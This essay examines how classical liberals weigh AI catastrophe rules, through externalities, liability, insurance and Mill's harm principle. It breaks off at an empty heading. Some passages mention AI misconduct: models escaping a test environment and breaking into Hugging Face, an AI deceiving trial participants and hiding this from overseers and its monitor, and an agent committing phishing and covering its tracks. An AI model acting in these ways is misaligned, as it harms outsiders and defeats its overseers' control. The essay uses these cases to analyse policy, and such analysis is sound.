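# AI risk rules and classical liberalism: externalities, the harm principle and the charge of central planning

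## The dispute and its basic terms

Classical liberalism is the view that the state should mainly protect persons, property and contracts under general laws, which are known beforehand, apply to everyone alike and serve no particular person's plan. Beyond that, classical liberals want people to arrange their lives and business among themselves, and they have usually opposed special rules for new technologies. They are divided over artificial intelligence. Some now accept a narrow set of rules to prevent an AI catastrophe, because they have always considered protecting people from one another to be the state's job. Others see much the same rules as a return to central planning, in which an authority directs what people produce, who produces it and for which ends.

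The dispute intensified in 2026. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, calls himself a classical liberal. He opposes almost all AI regulation but supports state management of catastrophic risks, as he explained in *Before Leviathan Wakes*, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. According to Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’*, former allies who want AI to advance as fast as possible had already denounced him as a "safetyist" for co-writing a newspaper article in favour of guardrails. In September, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower gains in AI capabilities. Amodei heads Anthropic, a frontier developer, which is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Later that month, the policy analyst Adam Thierer, in City Journal's *What Hayek Can Teach Us About AI Safety*, likened such proposals to the "planner's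 mentality" of the old socialist economists. The European Union, California and New York already have AI acts (Hoover Institution, 2026).

### Mill, Hayek and Nozick

Libertarianism is the stricter form of classical liberalism. Many libertarians start from the non-aggression principle, the rule that no one may be the first to use or threaten force against a person or their property. The two labels overlap in everyday use. Ball jokes that "classical liberal" is what grown-up libertarians call themselves to avoid confusion with the adolescent kind, and adds that the label signals some acceptance of the state's role in defence and infrastructure.

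Most of the principles both camps could appeal to come from three writers. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill published *On Liberty* in 1859 to argue against the power of majorities to dictate how individuals live, through law and social pressure. His harm principle allows the use of power against a person's will only to prevent harm to others.

The economist Friedrich Hayek wrote *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) and the essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945) against the socialist planning that many Western intellectuals then favoured. His best-known argument, the knowledge problem, is that the facts needed to direct an economy are scattered among many people and no authority can gather them.

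In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick argued against anarchists, who think no state is legitimate, and egalitarians such as John Rawls, who want the state to redistribute wealth. He pictured each person's rights as a protected area with a boundary, and called an act that enters another person's area a boundary crossing.

None of these writers discussed frontier AI, so every claim about what they would allow is an extension of what they said on other subjects. Hayek's readers have extended his arguments furthest. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) observes that for decades people used them to reject all kinds of regulation, including rules on the release of new products. People who cite Hayek against AI rules are doing the same. Whether his books support this depends on what he said about the laws a free society needs, which is a different subject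 from economic planning.

### Externalities and third parties

The economic side of the dispute rests on the idea of an externality, which is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who are not party to it and that no price reflects. Factory smoke is the standard example. Suppose a factory spends $80 to make a good worth $100 to a customer, and the smoke does $30 of damage to the neighbours' paint, washing and lungs. The good costs $110 in all, $10 more than it is worth, so making it leaves people worse off overall. The sale goes ahead anyway because neither the factory nor the customer pays the $30.

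An externality is not by itself an argument for regulation. *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib's defence of markets and democracy for the far future, follows the economist Ronald Coase in treating externalities as failed bargains. In the example, the neighbours would gain by paying the factory $25 not to make the good, because they would avoid $30 of damage and the factory would give up at most $20 of profit. Such deals seldom happen because finding one another, agreeing on a sum and collecting it is costly for thousands of neighbours. A court can achieve much the same result by making the factory pay for the damage, so that the good is no longer worth producing. Economists say the factory has internalised the cost. Goldstein and Salib count both this liability and taxes set to match the damage among the ordinary tools of a liberal society.

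The neighbours in the example are third parties. With AI, a third party, or outsider, is someone who neither builds, buys nor uses an AI system but may be hurt by it. Classical liberals are usually content to let adults take risks with their own lives and money, but they care a great deal about harm to outsiders. A company that uses a chatbot for its bookkeeping chose to do so, can read the terms and can stop paying, whereas a patient whose hospital's systems fail after an AI-assisted cyberattack made no such choice. Smoke does damage every working day, but an AI catastrophe may never happen, so much of the argument is over whether exposing people to a mere chance of damage counts as doing something to them.

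### Three routes to catastrophe

A catastrophic risk is a chance of very large loss of life or property. An existential risk is a catastrophic risk that threatens humanity's survival. Usage varies, which can mislead readers. Ball uses "catastrophic" only for extremely damaging events that people cause by misusing an AI system. He uses "existential risk" to mean an AI that itself sets out to kill or enslave humanity, and he is sceptical of that risk. His two terms therefore differ in who does the damage. It is clearer to distinguish them only by the size of the loss and to treat the cause separately.

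There are three such causes. The most familiar is misuse, in which a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, such as by attacking power plants or making a biological weapon. The developer does not carry out the attack, but Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether anyone can misuse a system in these ways depends on the safeguards its developers install and how they test them. This is an awkward case for a liberal theory of responsibility because another person's free choice stands between the company and the victim.

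An accident is unintended harm caused by a mistake in design, testing or operation. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) describe a series of accidents from the summer of 2026, when badly designed experiments at AI companies led to cyberattacks on the firm Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The models were still in development and had no customers, so customer misuse was not the cause.

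The remaining route is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues a course that its operators do not want and cannot reliably stop. Amodei says the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can inspect its internal workings, and whether they are willing or obliged to withhold it when they see signs of a problem.

Accidents and loss of control overlap, and the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, fits both categories. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its own models when they escaped the test environment and broke into some of Hugging Face's systems. MacCarthy and Beier blame inadequate testing procedures, which makes the event an accident. The escape itself could also be called a small loss of control. The event fell far short of a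 catastrophe and is weak evidence about how likely one is, but it shows that an AI company can harm an outsider with a model it has never sold or released.

### Liability and rules in advance

The law can respond to dangers like these before or after they cause harm. Liability is a duty to pay for harm after it has happened (*ex post*). A rule in advance is a legal duty that applies before any harm happens (*ex ante*), such as a duty to test a model, publish a safety plan or obtain a licence. With factory smoke, liability lets neighbours sue over their ruined washing, while a rule in advance requires a filter on every chimney, whether or not anyone has complained.

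Classical liberals tend to prefer liability because it leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which knows its own business best, and costs nothing to those who hurt nobody. Liability also seems to suit a field in which experts disagree, because a court deals with an injury that has already occurred. The court may have to decide whether the company took reasonable care, but it need not predict the future of a whole technology. Writers at LawAI, a legal research institute, argue that the deep disagreement over how dangerous AI is makes liability indispensable.

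At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Josh Hawley asked, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who was testifying, replied that litigation can take a decade or more. Marcus (2026) returned to the exchange in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* because he saw people on what he calls the technolibertarian right defending liability as though it were an argument against regulation. He points out that aviation has both. The comparison shows that the two can coexist, but it will not persuade someone who thinks that rules in advance are wrong in themselves, or that regulators will write them badly.

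Supporters of liability also have to account for companies that could not pay the damages they might cause. Such a company is called judgment-proof, and the part of the loss that it could never pay does little to deter it. An existential catastrophe is the extreme case, because no court would remain to hear a claim.

Some restraints involve no state compulsion. In October 2026 the White House and several leading companies published a voluntary commitment that points towards self-regulation of frontier AI. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" while noting that other questions remain open. Self-regulation of this kind avoids most liberal objections to state power, but it binds only those who choose to sign.

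### The question of harm and the question of means

The dispute involves two questions, and people on both sides tend to argue as if answering one settled the other. The question of harm is whether the state may restrain risky AI development at all. This depends on whether a developer who imposes a small chance of disaster on strangers harms them or crosses their boundaries. The question of means is whether the proposed restraints are of a kind that Mill, Hayek and Nozick allow.

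The harm principle and the objection to central planning are separate tests of a law. A town with foul air from factory smoke might forbid any chimney to emit more than a fixed amount of soot, or it might appoint a board to decide how much steel each mill should make and which mills should close. Both measures clean the air and address the same harm, but a follower of Hayek could accept the soot limit as a general rule and reject the board as central planning. A law forbidding everyone to play chess would also be a general rule, but Mill would still condemn it because chess players harm nobody.

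One can therefore consistently accept that AI may endanger outsiders and oppose most AI safety proposals. *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (Stout, 2026) comes close to this position. Kristian Stout, who writes on law and economics, accepts that AI is risky and worries mainly about misuse of particular capabilities. He criticises a scheme in which the government sets safety goals and licensed private bodies check whether AI systems meet them, with certified companies receiving benefits such as some protection from lawsuits. He argues that the scheme sounds like a market, but that the verifiers would need licences, access to company secrets, and power to compel disclosure and revoke certificates, so the state would still be involved through new intermediaries. The companies would also be paying their own examiners, as companies once paid the credit-rating agencies. He prefers clear, enforceable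 rules against specific kinds of misuse, perhaps with identity checks for customers who want the most sensitive capabilities. Ball, whose post prompted Stout's article, agrees that the danger deserves a response but wants private institutions to stand between the state and the AI companies.

Helen Toner, a prominent figure in AI safety policy, makes room for the same combination of views from the safety side. In *We're Arguing About AI Safety Wrong* (2025), she borrows the writer Virginia Postrel's contrast between dynamism, a preference for open-ended trial and error, and stasis, a preference for a controlled future. Toner, who came to Postrel's book on Thierer's recommendation, finds the contrast a clearer way to criticise the more controversial AI safety prescriptions. It allows someone to worry about AI and still think that some of the proposed remedies lean towards stasis.

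People can also support government involvement without believing that AI developers wrong anyone. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *A simple model of AI governance* (2026), trusts private companies with powerful AI more than he trusts any government. He still wants governments to have some control, "but not too much control", because he expects a government with no say to seize the whole industry. His advice is meant to keep the state from doing something worse, so a reader could follow it without any view on whether AI developers harm anyone. A strict libertarian might reply that fear of a larger intrusion does not make a smaller one just.

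Which cases a proposed policy covers depends on the route to catastrophe its author has in mind. Stout's rules against misuse and his identity checks on customers address people who use a model to do harm. They would have done little for Hugging Face in July, when the models were still inside the company that built them and no outside user had asked them for anything. A rule that covers such a case has to apply to how a developer trains and tests its systems, and critics are quickest to see central planning in rules of that kind.

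## The case that AI risk is an unpaid cost imposed on outsiders

A rule on how a company trains and tests its own software needs some reason other than protecting its customers. One economic argument is that developers collect the gains from building powerful systems, while people outside the industry bear part of the risk without compensation. On this view, the danger from AI is an externality, like factory smoke.

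People who disagree about nearly everything else in AI policy make this argument. Dean Ball uses it to defend the few AI rules he supports. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil uses it to argue that courts should have the main role in controlling the risk. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could kill everyone, argued in 2023 that even an uncompromising libertarian should want AI developers to pay the public for the risk or stop.

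### Expected external cost

Economists calculate the expected external cost of an activity as p × H, where p is the probability that the activity causes a disaster and H is the damage to outsiders. H excludes harm to the company itself and to its customers, who, as Weil points out in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), can switch to a competitor or demand compensation.

Suppose a new model has a one in 1,000 chance of enabling a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage to hospitals, banks and power plants and to the people who rely on them. The expected external cost is $5 billion. Suppose the model is also worth a combined $4 billion to its developer and customers after ordinary expenses. Releasing it would then cause an expected net loss of $1 billion, but a developer that ignores outsiders counts only the $4 billion gain and releases it anyway.

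Now suppose that extra testing would cost $1 billion and halve the chance of an attack. The expected external cost falls to $2.5 billion, and the release has an expected net benefit of $500 million. The developer still has no financial reason to test, because it would pay the $1 billion while the $2.5 billion reduction in expected harm would go to outsiders. This incentive problem exists even if nobody at the company is malicious or careless.

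Rivalry between developers adds to the problem, because a company that spends money for the sake of outsiders gives an advantage to any rival that does not. Before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it filed an S-1, the document in which a company describes its business and risks to American investors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned in the filing that added safety testing could affect its competitive position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the company will not slow down alone, although its chief executive had called for slower progress two months earlier.

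Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else, and calls for a second prospectus. The complaint is a little hard on Anthropic, since a prospectus exists to inform people who might buy shares, but outsiders, unlike those people, cannot decline the risk.

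### A company that cannot pay

Liability should solve the problem if the developer can pay the damages. A developer liable for the full $5 trillion would weigh $5 billion in expected damages against its $4 billion, so it would either test the model or shelve it. Ball's third reason for catastrophic-risk rules, given in Hyperdimensional, is that no developer could pay that much. He imagines an attacker using an Anthropic model to do $5 trillion of damage when the company is worth $800 billion. Anthropic would be insolvent long before it had paid the full amount, and it would lose nothing more if the attack were even larger.

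The company can pay at most $800 billion of the $5 trillion in harm, or 16%. More generally, suppose an attack has probability p and would cause harm H, and the company can pay at most W. When H is larger than W, the company expects to pay p × W while outsiders expect to suffer p × H, so the company's share is W/H. The probability cancels out, so the company bears at most 16 cents of each dollar of expected harm whether the chance of the attack is one in ten or one in a million. People who strongly disagree about the odds of a catastrophe can therefore agree about what share of the expected harm the company would leave unpaid.

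Anthropic's value has grown since Ball chose his figures. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (The Straits Times, 2026) puts it at roughly $1.75 trillion at the close of the first day of trading. At that value, the company's share of the damage from the same attack would rise to 35 cents on the dollar, and outsiders would bear the other 65. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) puts the value at the same close at $1.3 trillion, which would make the company's share 26 cents.

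Even these shares overstate what victims could collect. A stock price reflects the profits that investors expect, and they would not expect much from a company whose product had just helped to wreck hospitals and power plants. Victims could collect only from what the company still owned. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand before the sale, which is 2.6% of $5 trillion. Adding the $81 billion that the sale raised brings the figure to about 4%. The company had also committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, so its suppliers might be competing with the victims for the same money.

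The table gives the largest share of the damage that a company could pay, for three values of W.

| Damage to outsiders | W = $131 billion (cash before the share sale) | W = $800 billion (Ball's figure) | W = $1.75 trillion (value at first close) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| $1 trillion | 13% | 80% | 100% |
| $5 trillion | 2.6% | 16% | 35% |
| $50 trillion | 0.3% | 1.6% | 3.5% |

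A cap on losses also affects which risks a company prefers. One design for a system might have a one in ten chance of doing $50 billion of damage, and another a one in 1,000 chance of doing $5 trillion. The expected external cost of each is $5 billion. A company worth $1.75 trillion expects to pay the full $5 billion for the first design but only $1.75 billion for the second, so liability nudges it towards the design with the rarer and larger disaster. It would also gain nothing by limiting the damage from that disaster to $2 trillion, since that would still ruin it.

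Ball infers that companies have little incentive to avoid catastrophes where doing so costs them real money now. The $1 billion test, which halves a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, saves a company worth $800 billion only $400 million in expected damages. For a company worth $1.75 trillion, the saving is $875 million. Neither would buy the test at $1 billion, but both would buy it at $300 million. A company with a lot to lose therefore takes cheap precautions but skips expensive ones that would be worthwhile for society as a whole. One reader replied to Ball that developers with a reputation for safety should also be able to raise money and buy insurance on better terms. That gives them another reason to be careful, but investors can lose no more than they put in, so their interest in safety is limited in much the same way.

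### From liability towards rules in advance

After a disaster, a court can take no more than the company has. To make the company account for harm beyond that amount, the state has to act beforehand, while the company can still pay and the potential victims are still alive.

Compulsory insurance is the mildest way to make companies pay for the risks they impose on others. Soares gives the example of a hundred people, each with a 1% chance of causing damage worth ten times what they could pay. On average one of them will cause such damage, so if each puts a tenth of their wealth into a common pool, the pool can cover it. He argues that without insurance, capping a wrongdoer's losses at what they own in effect subsidizes taking risks with other people's lives and property. Many countries already require motorists to carry insurance for the same reason. An insurance requirement restricts companies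 before they have hurt anyone, because they can't operate uninsured, but it still lets them decide how to be safe.

Anthropic warned in its filing, EconoTimes reports, that a catastrophic incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise. For losses on that scale, the state could instead tax the risk, setting the tax to match the damage, as the English economist Arthur Pigou proposed in 1920. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, favour taxing AI for several purposes but acknowledge that a corrective tax works badly when the damage is hard to estimate. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, compares AI with carbon dioxide. Economists can say roughly how much danger a tonne of carbon dioxide adds, but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. With AI, he thinks, nobody can say how much danger a given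 training decision adds, but investigators can often trace an actual injury to a particular system and its makers. Liability therefore suits AI better than a tax does, while a tax suits carbon.

The remaining option is to require the precaution itself. A law that makes the developer carry out the $1 billion test works even if the company would be penniless after a disaster. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, the policy researchers whom Weil was answering, argue that tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful injury, should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Under such a law, though, the regulator has to know that the test is worth $1 billion, a judgment that liability would leave to the company. The judgment-proof problem gives classical liberals a reason to accept rules set in advance, but Hayek's objection is strongest against such rules.

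### Mending liability instead

Weil thinks this gives up on the courts too soon. He accepts that no court can collect damages for an uninsurable catastrophe. His remedy is to make developers pay for the risk of one when a small-scale failure could easily have been far worse.

Weil imagines an AI system in charge of a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from its human overseers and the AI system that monitors it. One hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of damage on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which Weil would add to the award as punitive damages, at $20 million for each participant. The company would pay for the risk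 while it was still able to, and other developers would learn how much they could owe for taking a similar one.

The $2 billion award is enough only if every such risky deployment ends in court. If only one in ten produces an injury that people can sue over, a developer expects to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, and the award would have to be ten times larger to make up the difference. Weil admits that his remedy works poorly if small disasters rarely precede large ones. He sees no strong reason to expect that pattern, and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face gives him some support. It did limited, compensable damage while revealing a failure of control, which makes it a natural candidate for his remedy.

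American courts would have to change how they award punitive damages. They usually reserve them for malice or recklessness, and they dislike awards that are a large multiple of the compensation. In the drug trial, the multiple would be 200. Weil thinks that state courts have the power to relax both limits and that legislatures could do it faster. Juries would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that did not happen. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some such estimate, and that a jury would make it later than a regulator would, after seeing how a particular system failed. This is a good answer to people who trust a regulator's estimate, but it is less persuasive to those who think that nobody can make one.

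Weil also wants strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under the usual standard, negligence, a victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and courts interpret that narrowly. Weil notes that if the driver of a large SUV hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a lighter car would have done. He expects courts to treat AI developers the same way, checking whether they followed established safety practices but never whether they should have built the system at all. A company that has to pay either way must ask that question itself, and it also has a reason to look for safety methods that no regulator has thought of.

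A case that would fall under a Rhode Island bill Weil helped design illustrates the difference. A user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal identities, and then covers its tracks. The user has not been careless. Under current law, the victims would have to identify a precaution that the developer neglected, and there may be none. The bill would make the developer pay if a person who did the same thing would be liable, and if neither the user nor any firm that had modified the model intended or could have foreseen what the agent did.

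The economist Robin Hanson's *Foom Liability* combines strict liability, punitive damages and compulsory insurance for cases in which an AI system rapidly becomes very powerful ("foom" is slang for such a jump). It sets damages by the formula D = (M + H) × F^N, where H is the harm that victims suffered, M is a fixed amount greater than zero, F is a multiplier greater than one, and N is the number of listed conditions that the case meets. If M is $10 million and F is 2, an injury of $10 million that meets five of the conditions costs the company $640 million. Under this formula, the jury doesn't have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but whoever sets M and F has to make a similar judgement.

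Another post with nearly the same title, *foom liability*, defends Hanson's idea as better than a pause, though its author first took it for something close to a ban. The idea would require the most ambitious developers to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. For a company with $131 billion in hand, this adds little to what victims could collect, but it gives an insurer a financial reason to study the danger carefully. Trout (2024) proposes a compulsory state programme in which developers above a computing-power threshold pay a risk-based fee for each training run. The government receives the fee whether or not the company survives a disaster, but an agency has to set the price.

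Weil also ends up proposing a rule that applies in advance. He would have legislatures require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. Developers could deploy a model only if an insurer agreed to cover them or investors put up enough capital. He calls this a hybrid of the two approaches. The requirement takes effect at deployment, so it would not have covered the models that attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. He rejects the American arrangement for nuclear power, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which makes operators insure up to a limit and leaves the public to bear any loss above it. He wants companies to worry about those larger losses, and the limit protects them from having to.

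Weil also concedes that some harms have a chain of causes too long for a court to assign liability. Suppose Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it, OpenAI rushes out a system to stay ahead of them, and that system hurts someone. No court would hold Meta liable. Weil therefore allows that the state may have to regulate openly published models directly. He still disagrees with those who favour regulation about how much liability can achieve, but he no longer holds the pure position that the law should wait for an injury.

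### Apocalypse insurance

Ordinary insurance doesn't work for a disaster that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to make a claim. An insurer could therefore sell a policy against it for next to nothing. Soares proposes "apocalypse insurance", which would reverse the order of payment so that the payout comes before the disaster.

Soares starts from the old saying that a person's right to swing his fists ends at his neighbour's nose. A factory owner whose lead dust threatens the child next door should pay for the damage, and if the bill is high enough he will contain the dust or use another metal. Soares considers it a roundabout sort of theft when someone risks other people's lives and could not pay for the harm, because that person keeps the winnings if the gamble succeeds and the others bear the losses if it fails. If the gamble could kill everyone, compensation is possible only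 beforehand, so he concludes that the developer must immediately pay every person whose life it puts at risk, in exchange for permission to take that risk.

Soares compares this to air travel. A plane flying over people's houses has a slight chance of crashing into them. A strict libertarian could charge for that danger, and even a very small charge would encourage safer planes. Soares thinks AI developers would owe far more because they are significantly endangering everyone. A reckless developer would pay more than a careful one, and a developer that could not afford the charge would have to shut down. He leaves open whether developers also owe something for the future people who would never exist if the world ended.

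One critic remarked that a payment made in advance is not really insurance. Nobody pools a risk, and the money changes hands whether or not the disaster comes. The payment is closer to buying permission, and Nozick discussed at length whether buying permission makes it acceptable to endanger someone.

Soares does not expect anyone to adopt the scheme. He would prefer a world where nobody needed to use force because civilised people refused to trade with a developer that had not paid, just as they would shun a thief. He thinks humanity is not organised enough for this. But states have sometimes acted together against a common danger, as with nuclear weapons, so he wants them to enforce a worldwide halt until people understand what they are building or become capable of doing it properly. He calls government a last resort, which he turned to after years of unsuccessful technical research, and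 he doubts that the halt will work either.

The step from apocalypse insurance to a halt is harder to defend than the insurance itself. The insurance would let a developer proceed once it had paid, whereas a halt stops even a developer that could pay everyone. The halt follows only if the risk is so great that no developer could afford the premium, as Soares believes. By the same reasoning, someone who puts the risk at a fraction of a percent would charge developers a large premium rather than stop them.

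### What the bill would come to

One critic of the scheme tried to calculate what AI companies would owe, starting from forecasters' estimate of a 0.38% chance of an AI apocalypse by 2100. The critic valued the world at twenty times its annual output. Output was about $100 trillion in 2023, so the world is worth $2,000 trillion and the expected loss is $7.6 trillion. AI companies would together owe about $99 billion a year in 77 equal payments, so the critic's figure of about $100 billion is correct on these assumptions.

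The critic acknowledged that the assumptions leave out the value of human life. Dividing $2,000 trillion among 8.2 billion people gives about $244,000 each, including everything they own. A yearly bill of $100 billion would come to about $12 per person. American regulators commonly value a life at more than $10 million when they weigh safety rules. At $10 million a life, the same calculation gives about $4 trillion a year, more than twice what Anthropic was worth after its first day of trading.

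The probability matters just as much. Soares had in mind a risk of 10% or more, and at 10% the original $100 billion becomes about $2.6 trillion. Some objectors doubt that there is a correct probability. There are no past AI apocalypses from which to calculate a frequency, and if a probability only expresses someone's partial knowledge, the bill depends on whose opinion counts. Soares suggested that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, might supply the number. But traders who correctly bet on human extinction could not collect their winnings, so they would lack the usual incentive to be accurate.

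An official would probably set the figure, and this troubled a commenter who shared the libertarian wish to restrain government. Under the scheme, developers would pay for expected harm before they have done any. An official free to decide how much harm to expect could use that power against all sorts of activities that ought to flourish in a free society. Ordinary liability is less open to this abuse because a plaintiff has to show an injury.

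Very small probabilities are also a problem. The critic calculated that anyone with more than a one in 25 million chance of destroying the world would owe over $1 million a year, which might include a biology laboratory. The critic suspected that multiplying a tiny chance by an enormous loss was close to cheating, but admitted that it might be fair and that people may have poor intuitions about such odds.

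Even if people agreed on the probability, they would not accept the same price. Another objector would take a 16% chance of death for $1 million, but would refuse it for any sum if they already had $50 million. If a developer needs everyone's consent, one rich person can stop the developer. A court could set a fair price that everyone has to accept, but the developer would then be forcing people to sell their safety, and much of the scheme's appeal to libertarians came from the idea of a voluntary exchange. The difficulty is smaller for small risks, since hardly anyone would demand a fortune to let planes pass overhead. It is worst for the large risks that Soares had in mind.

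Soares would let developers pay partly in shares of the wealth that their technology creates, but the critic who worked out the invoice saw a loophole. Suppose OpenAI announces that if it builds a superintelligence, it will keep 10% of the universe and give humanity the rest. When the bill arrives, it offers to keep 9% instead. One percent of the universe is worth far more than $100 billion, so OpenAI has nominally paid, but it has handed nothing over and the danger is the same as before. Refusing such payments has a drawback too, because the charge might then rule out a project with a 0.38% chance of destroying the world and a 99% chance of creating a utopia. The promise also pays out only if humanity survives, and people would have to enforce it against a company that then controlled the most powerful technology in existence. Soares acknowledged that the future does not entirely belong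 to the developers to give away.

He replied to his critics that, by libertarian standards, it is wrong to take risks with what belongs to others without the means to cover the loss, so something has gone badly amiss if society lets AI developers carry on as they are. He said he had not been proposing a workable policy. The objections about price don't refute his argument, but they do show that it is possible to establish that a developer pays too little without knowing how much it should pay. Every way of calculating that amount depends on the probability of a disaster, although the shortfall in Ball's example does not.

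### Losses through competition

Not every loss that someone suffers because of AI is an external cost. Suppose a translator charges $100 for a document and an AI service does the same work equally well for $10. The translator loses $100 of income but has the time free for something else. The customer saves $90 and the AI service receives $10, so others gain every dollar the translator lost. By contrast, nobody receives the $30 that the factory's smoke destroys.

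Economists call losses like the translator's pecuniary externalities, because they reach people through prices, and do not normally treat them as a reason for intervention. Classical liberals reach the same conclusion because they hold that customers may spend their money where they like. If losing business to a better product counted as an injury, every inventor would need permission from the people whose trade the invention threatened. Jobs lost to AI may justify help for the unemployed, but they do not show that developers have imposed the kind of unpaid cost that this argument for regulation requires.

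Some economists dispute this. Faivre and Cen discuss worker displacement alongside pollution and other possible targets for an AI tax. They cite Falk and Tsoukalas, who argue that companies replacing staff with AI ignore the wider fall in consumer spending when those workers lose their wages. If they are right, the layoffs hurt businesses that had no part in the decision. But this argument is about spending in the economy as a whole, and it would not give the translator a complaint against the firm that undercut her.

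With electricity bills, it can be hard to tell a cost imposed on outsiders from the effect of ordinary competition. Faivre and Cen report that a utility in Ohio told households to expect a $27 increase in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. To the extent that data centres outbid other buyers for scarce power, households lose through competition. But if a utility builds capacity for data centres that then use less than they promised, and spreads the cost over everyone's bills, households pay for someone else's mistake. Ohio addresses the second problem by making large data centres pay for at least 85% of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

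The externality argument leaves out harm from competition, which is part of what people fear from advanced AI. One reply to Soares described AI systems gradually becoming better than people at everything, taking all the jobs and outbidding humans for land and other resources, until people have nothing even though nobody attacked or robbed them. The commenter thought that a libertarian would have to tell them they had lost fairly, and that objecting to such a future requires a different theory. Others answered that people could live off their property, for example by renting out land that AI systems need, so long as the law protected their ownership. The first commenter doubted that people who had been outcompeted would keep their property for long. Losing it to fraud or force would be an ordinary violation of their rights, but the externality argument would give no grounds for objecting if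 they sold it in a series of bad bargains.

### Can anyone invent an externality?

Even with competition excluded, people can apply the concept of an externality very broadly. Another commenter warned libertarians that the demand to "internalize your externalities" can be used to exploit them, because anyone who wants to restrict their liberty can simply make up an externality. A preacher could say that gay sex invites God to destroy the city with a hurricane, or a campaigner could demand a ban on hamburgers because cattle farming warms the climate.

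These examples call for different answers. Someone who admits that his litter harms wildlife, but won't pick it up or pay for its removal, is refusing to bear a cost he knows he has caused. A gay couple blamed for the hurricane can deny causing it. A society that charges people for external costs therefore needs courts, or similar institutions, that most people trust to decide what causes what. Most people accept that cattle farming has some effect on the climate, but that effect justifies a modest tax on hamburgers rather than a ban. An external cost justifies a charge in proportion to the damage, and many people who invoke externalities want something much harsher.

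Other claims fail even when the feelings behind them are real, as when people are unhappy that their neighbours take drugs or read offensive books. The legal scholar Alexander Volokh has listed reasons why a libertarian would usually not regulate speech to spare such feelings. People may have a natural right to speak. Offence is hard to measure and easy to fake, private bargains may deal with it better, a government that polices it may become dangerously powerful, and people who find that taking offence gets results may take more of it. AI catastrophe differs from offence in the most important respect, because death and wrecked power plants are injuries by anyone's definition. But two of Volokh's worries also apply to AI. The risk is hard to measure, and officials who charge for it could gain a lot of power.

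The externality argument holds up better under this scrutiny for some AI risks than for others. The dispute over cyberattacks is mainly about their frequency and scale, because AI systems have already broken into other people's computers and the victims can show what happened. Many sceptics of extinction risk deny that AI would cause extinction at all, much as the couple deny causing the hurricane. That comparison is unfair to people who fear extinction to the extent that they offer a mechanism others can examine and test. But the dispute is still about cause and effect, and calling the risk an externality does not settle it.

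A false claim of an externality does little damage under ordinary liability, because someone who cannot prove an injury collects nothing. It can do much more under insurance requirements, training fees or compulsory tests, where the developer pays before any harm occurs and somebody has to decide which predictions to believe. The size of a possible catastrophe strengthens the case for these tools, but they are also the ones that someone with an imaginary grievance could most easily misuse.

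## What Mill's harm principle says about risk

A negative externality does not by itself give the state a right to use force. A classical liberal also needs a principle about when force is justified, and Mill's is the best known. In *On Liberty*, Mill wrote of power used "to prevent harm to others". Prevention has to happen before the harm does, so the principle can apply to an AI developer whose model has not yet hurt anyone.

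### Damage and probability of damage

Mill mentions risk directly in the last chapter of *On Liberty*, where he applies his principle to practical cases. He writes that only "damage, or probability of damage, to the interests of others" can justify society's interference, but he warns that it does not always do so.

Mill's examples of damage the state should leave alone come from fair contests. Someone who succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination gains from other people's wasted effort and disappointment. Mill thinks everyone is better off if such effects do not deter people, and that society should step in only against fraud, treachery or force. A translator who loses her customers to an AI service is in much the same position as the disappointed candidate.

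Mill also gives reasons not to interfere in other cases. A person may behave better when left to his own discretion, or the attempt to control him may do more harm than it prevents. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, David Brink concludes that for Mill harm to others is always a reason to regulate, but other reasons can outweigh it. A regulator who proved that an AI model endangered strangers would still have to show that the proposed rule did more good than harm.

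### What makes a risk definite

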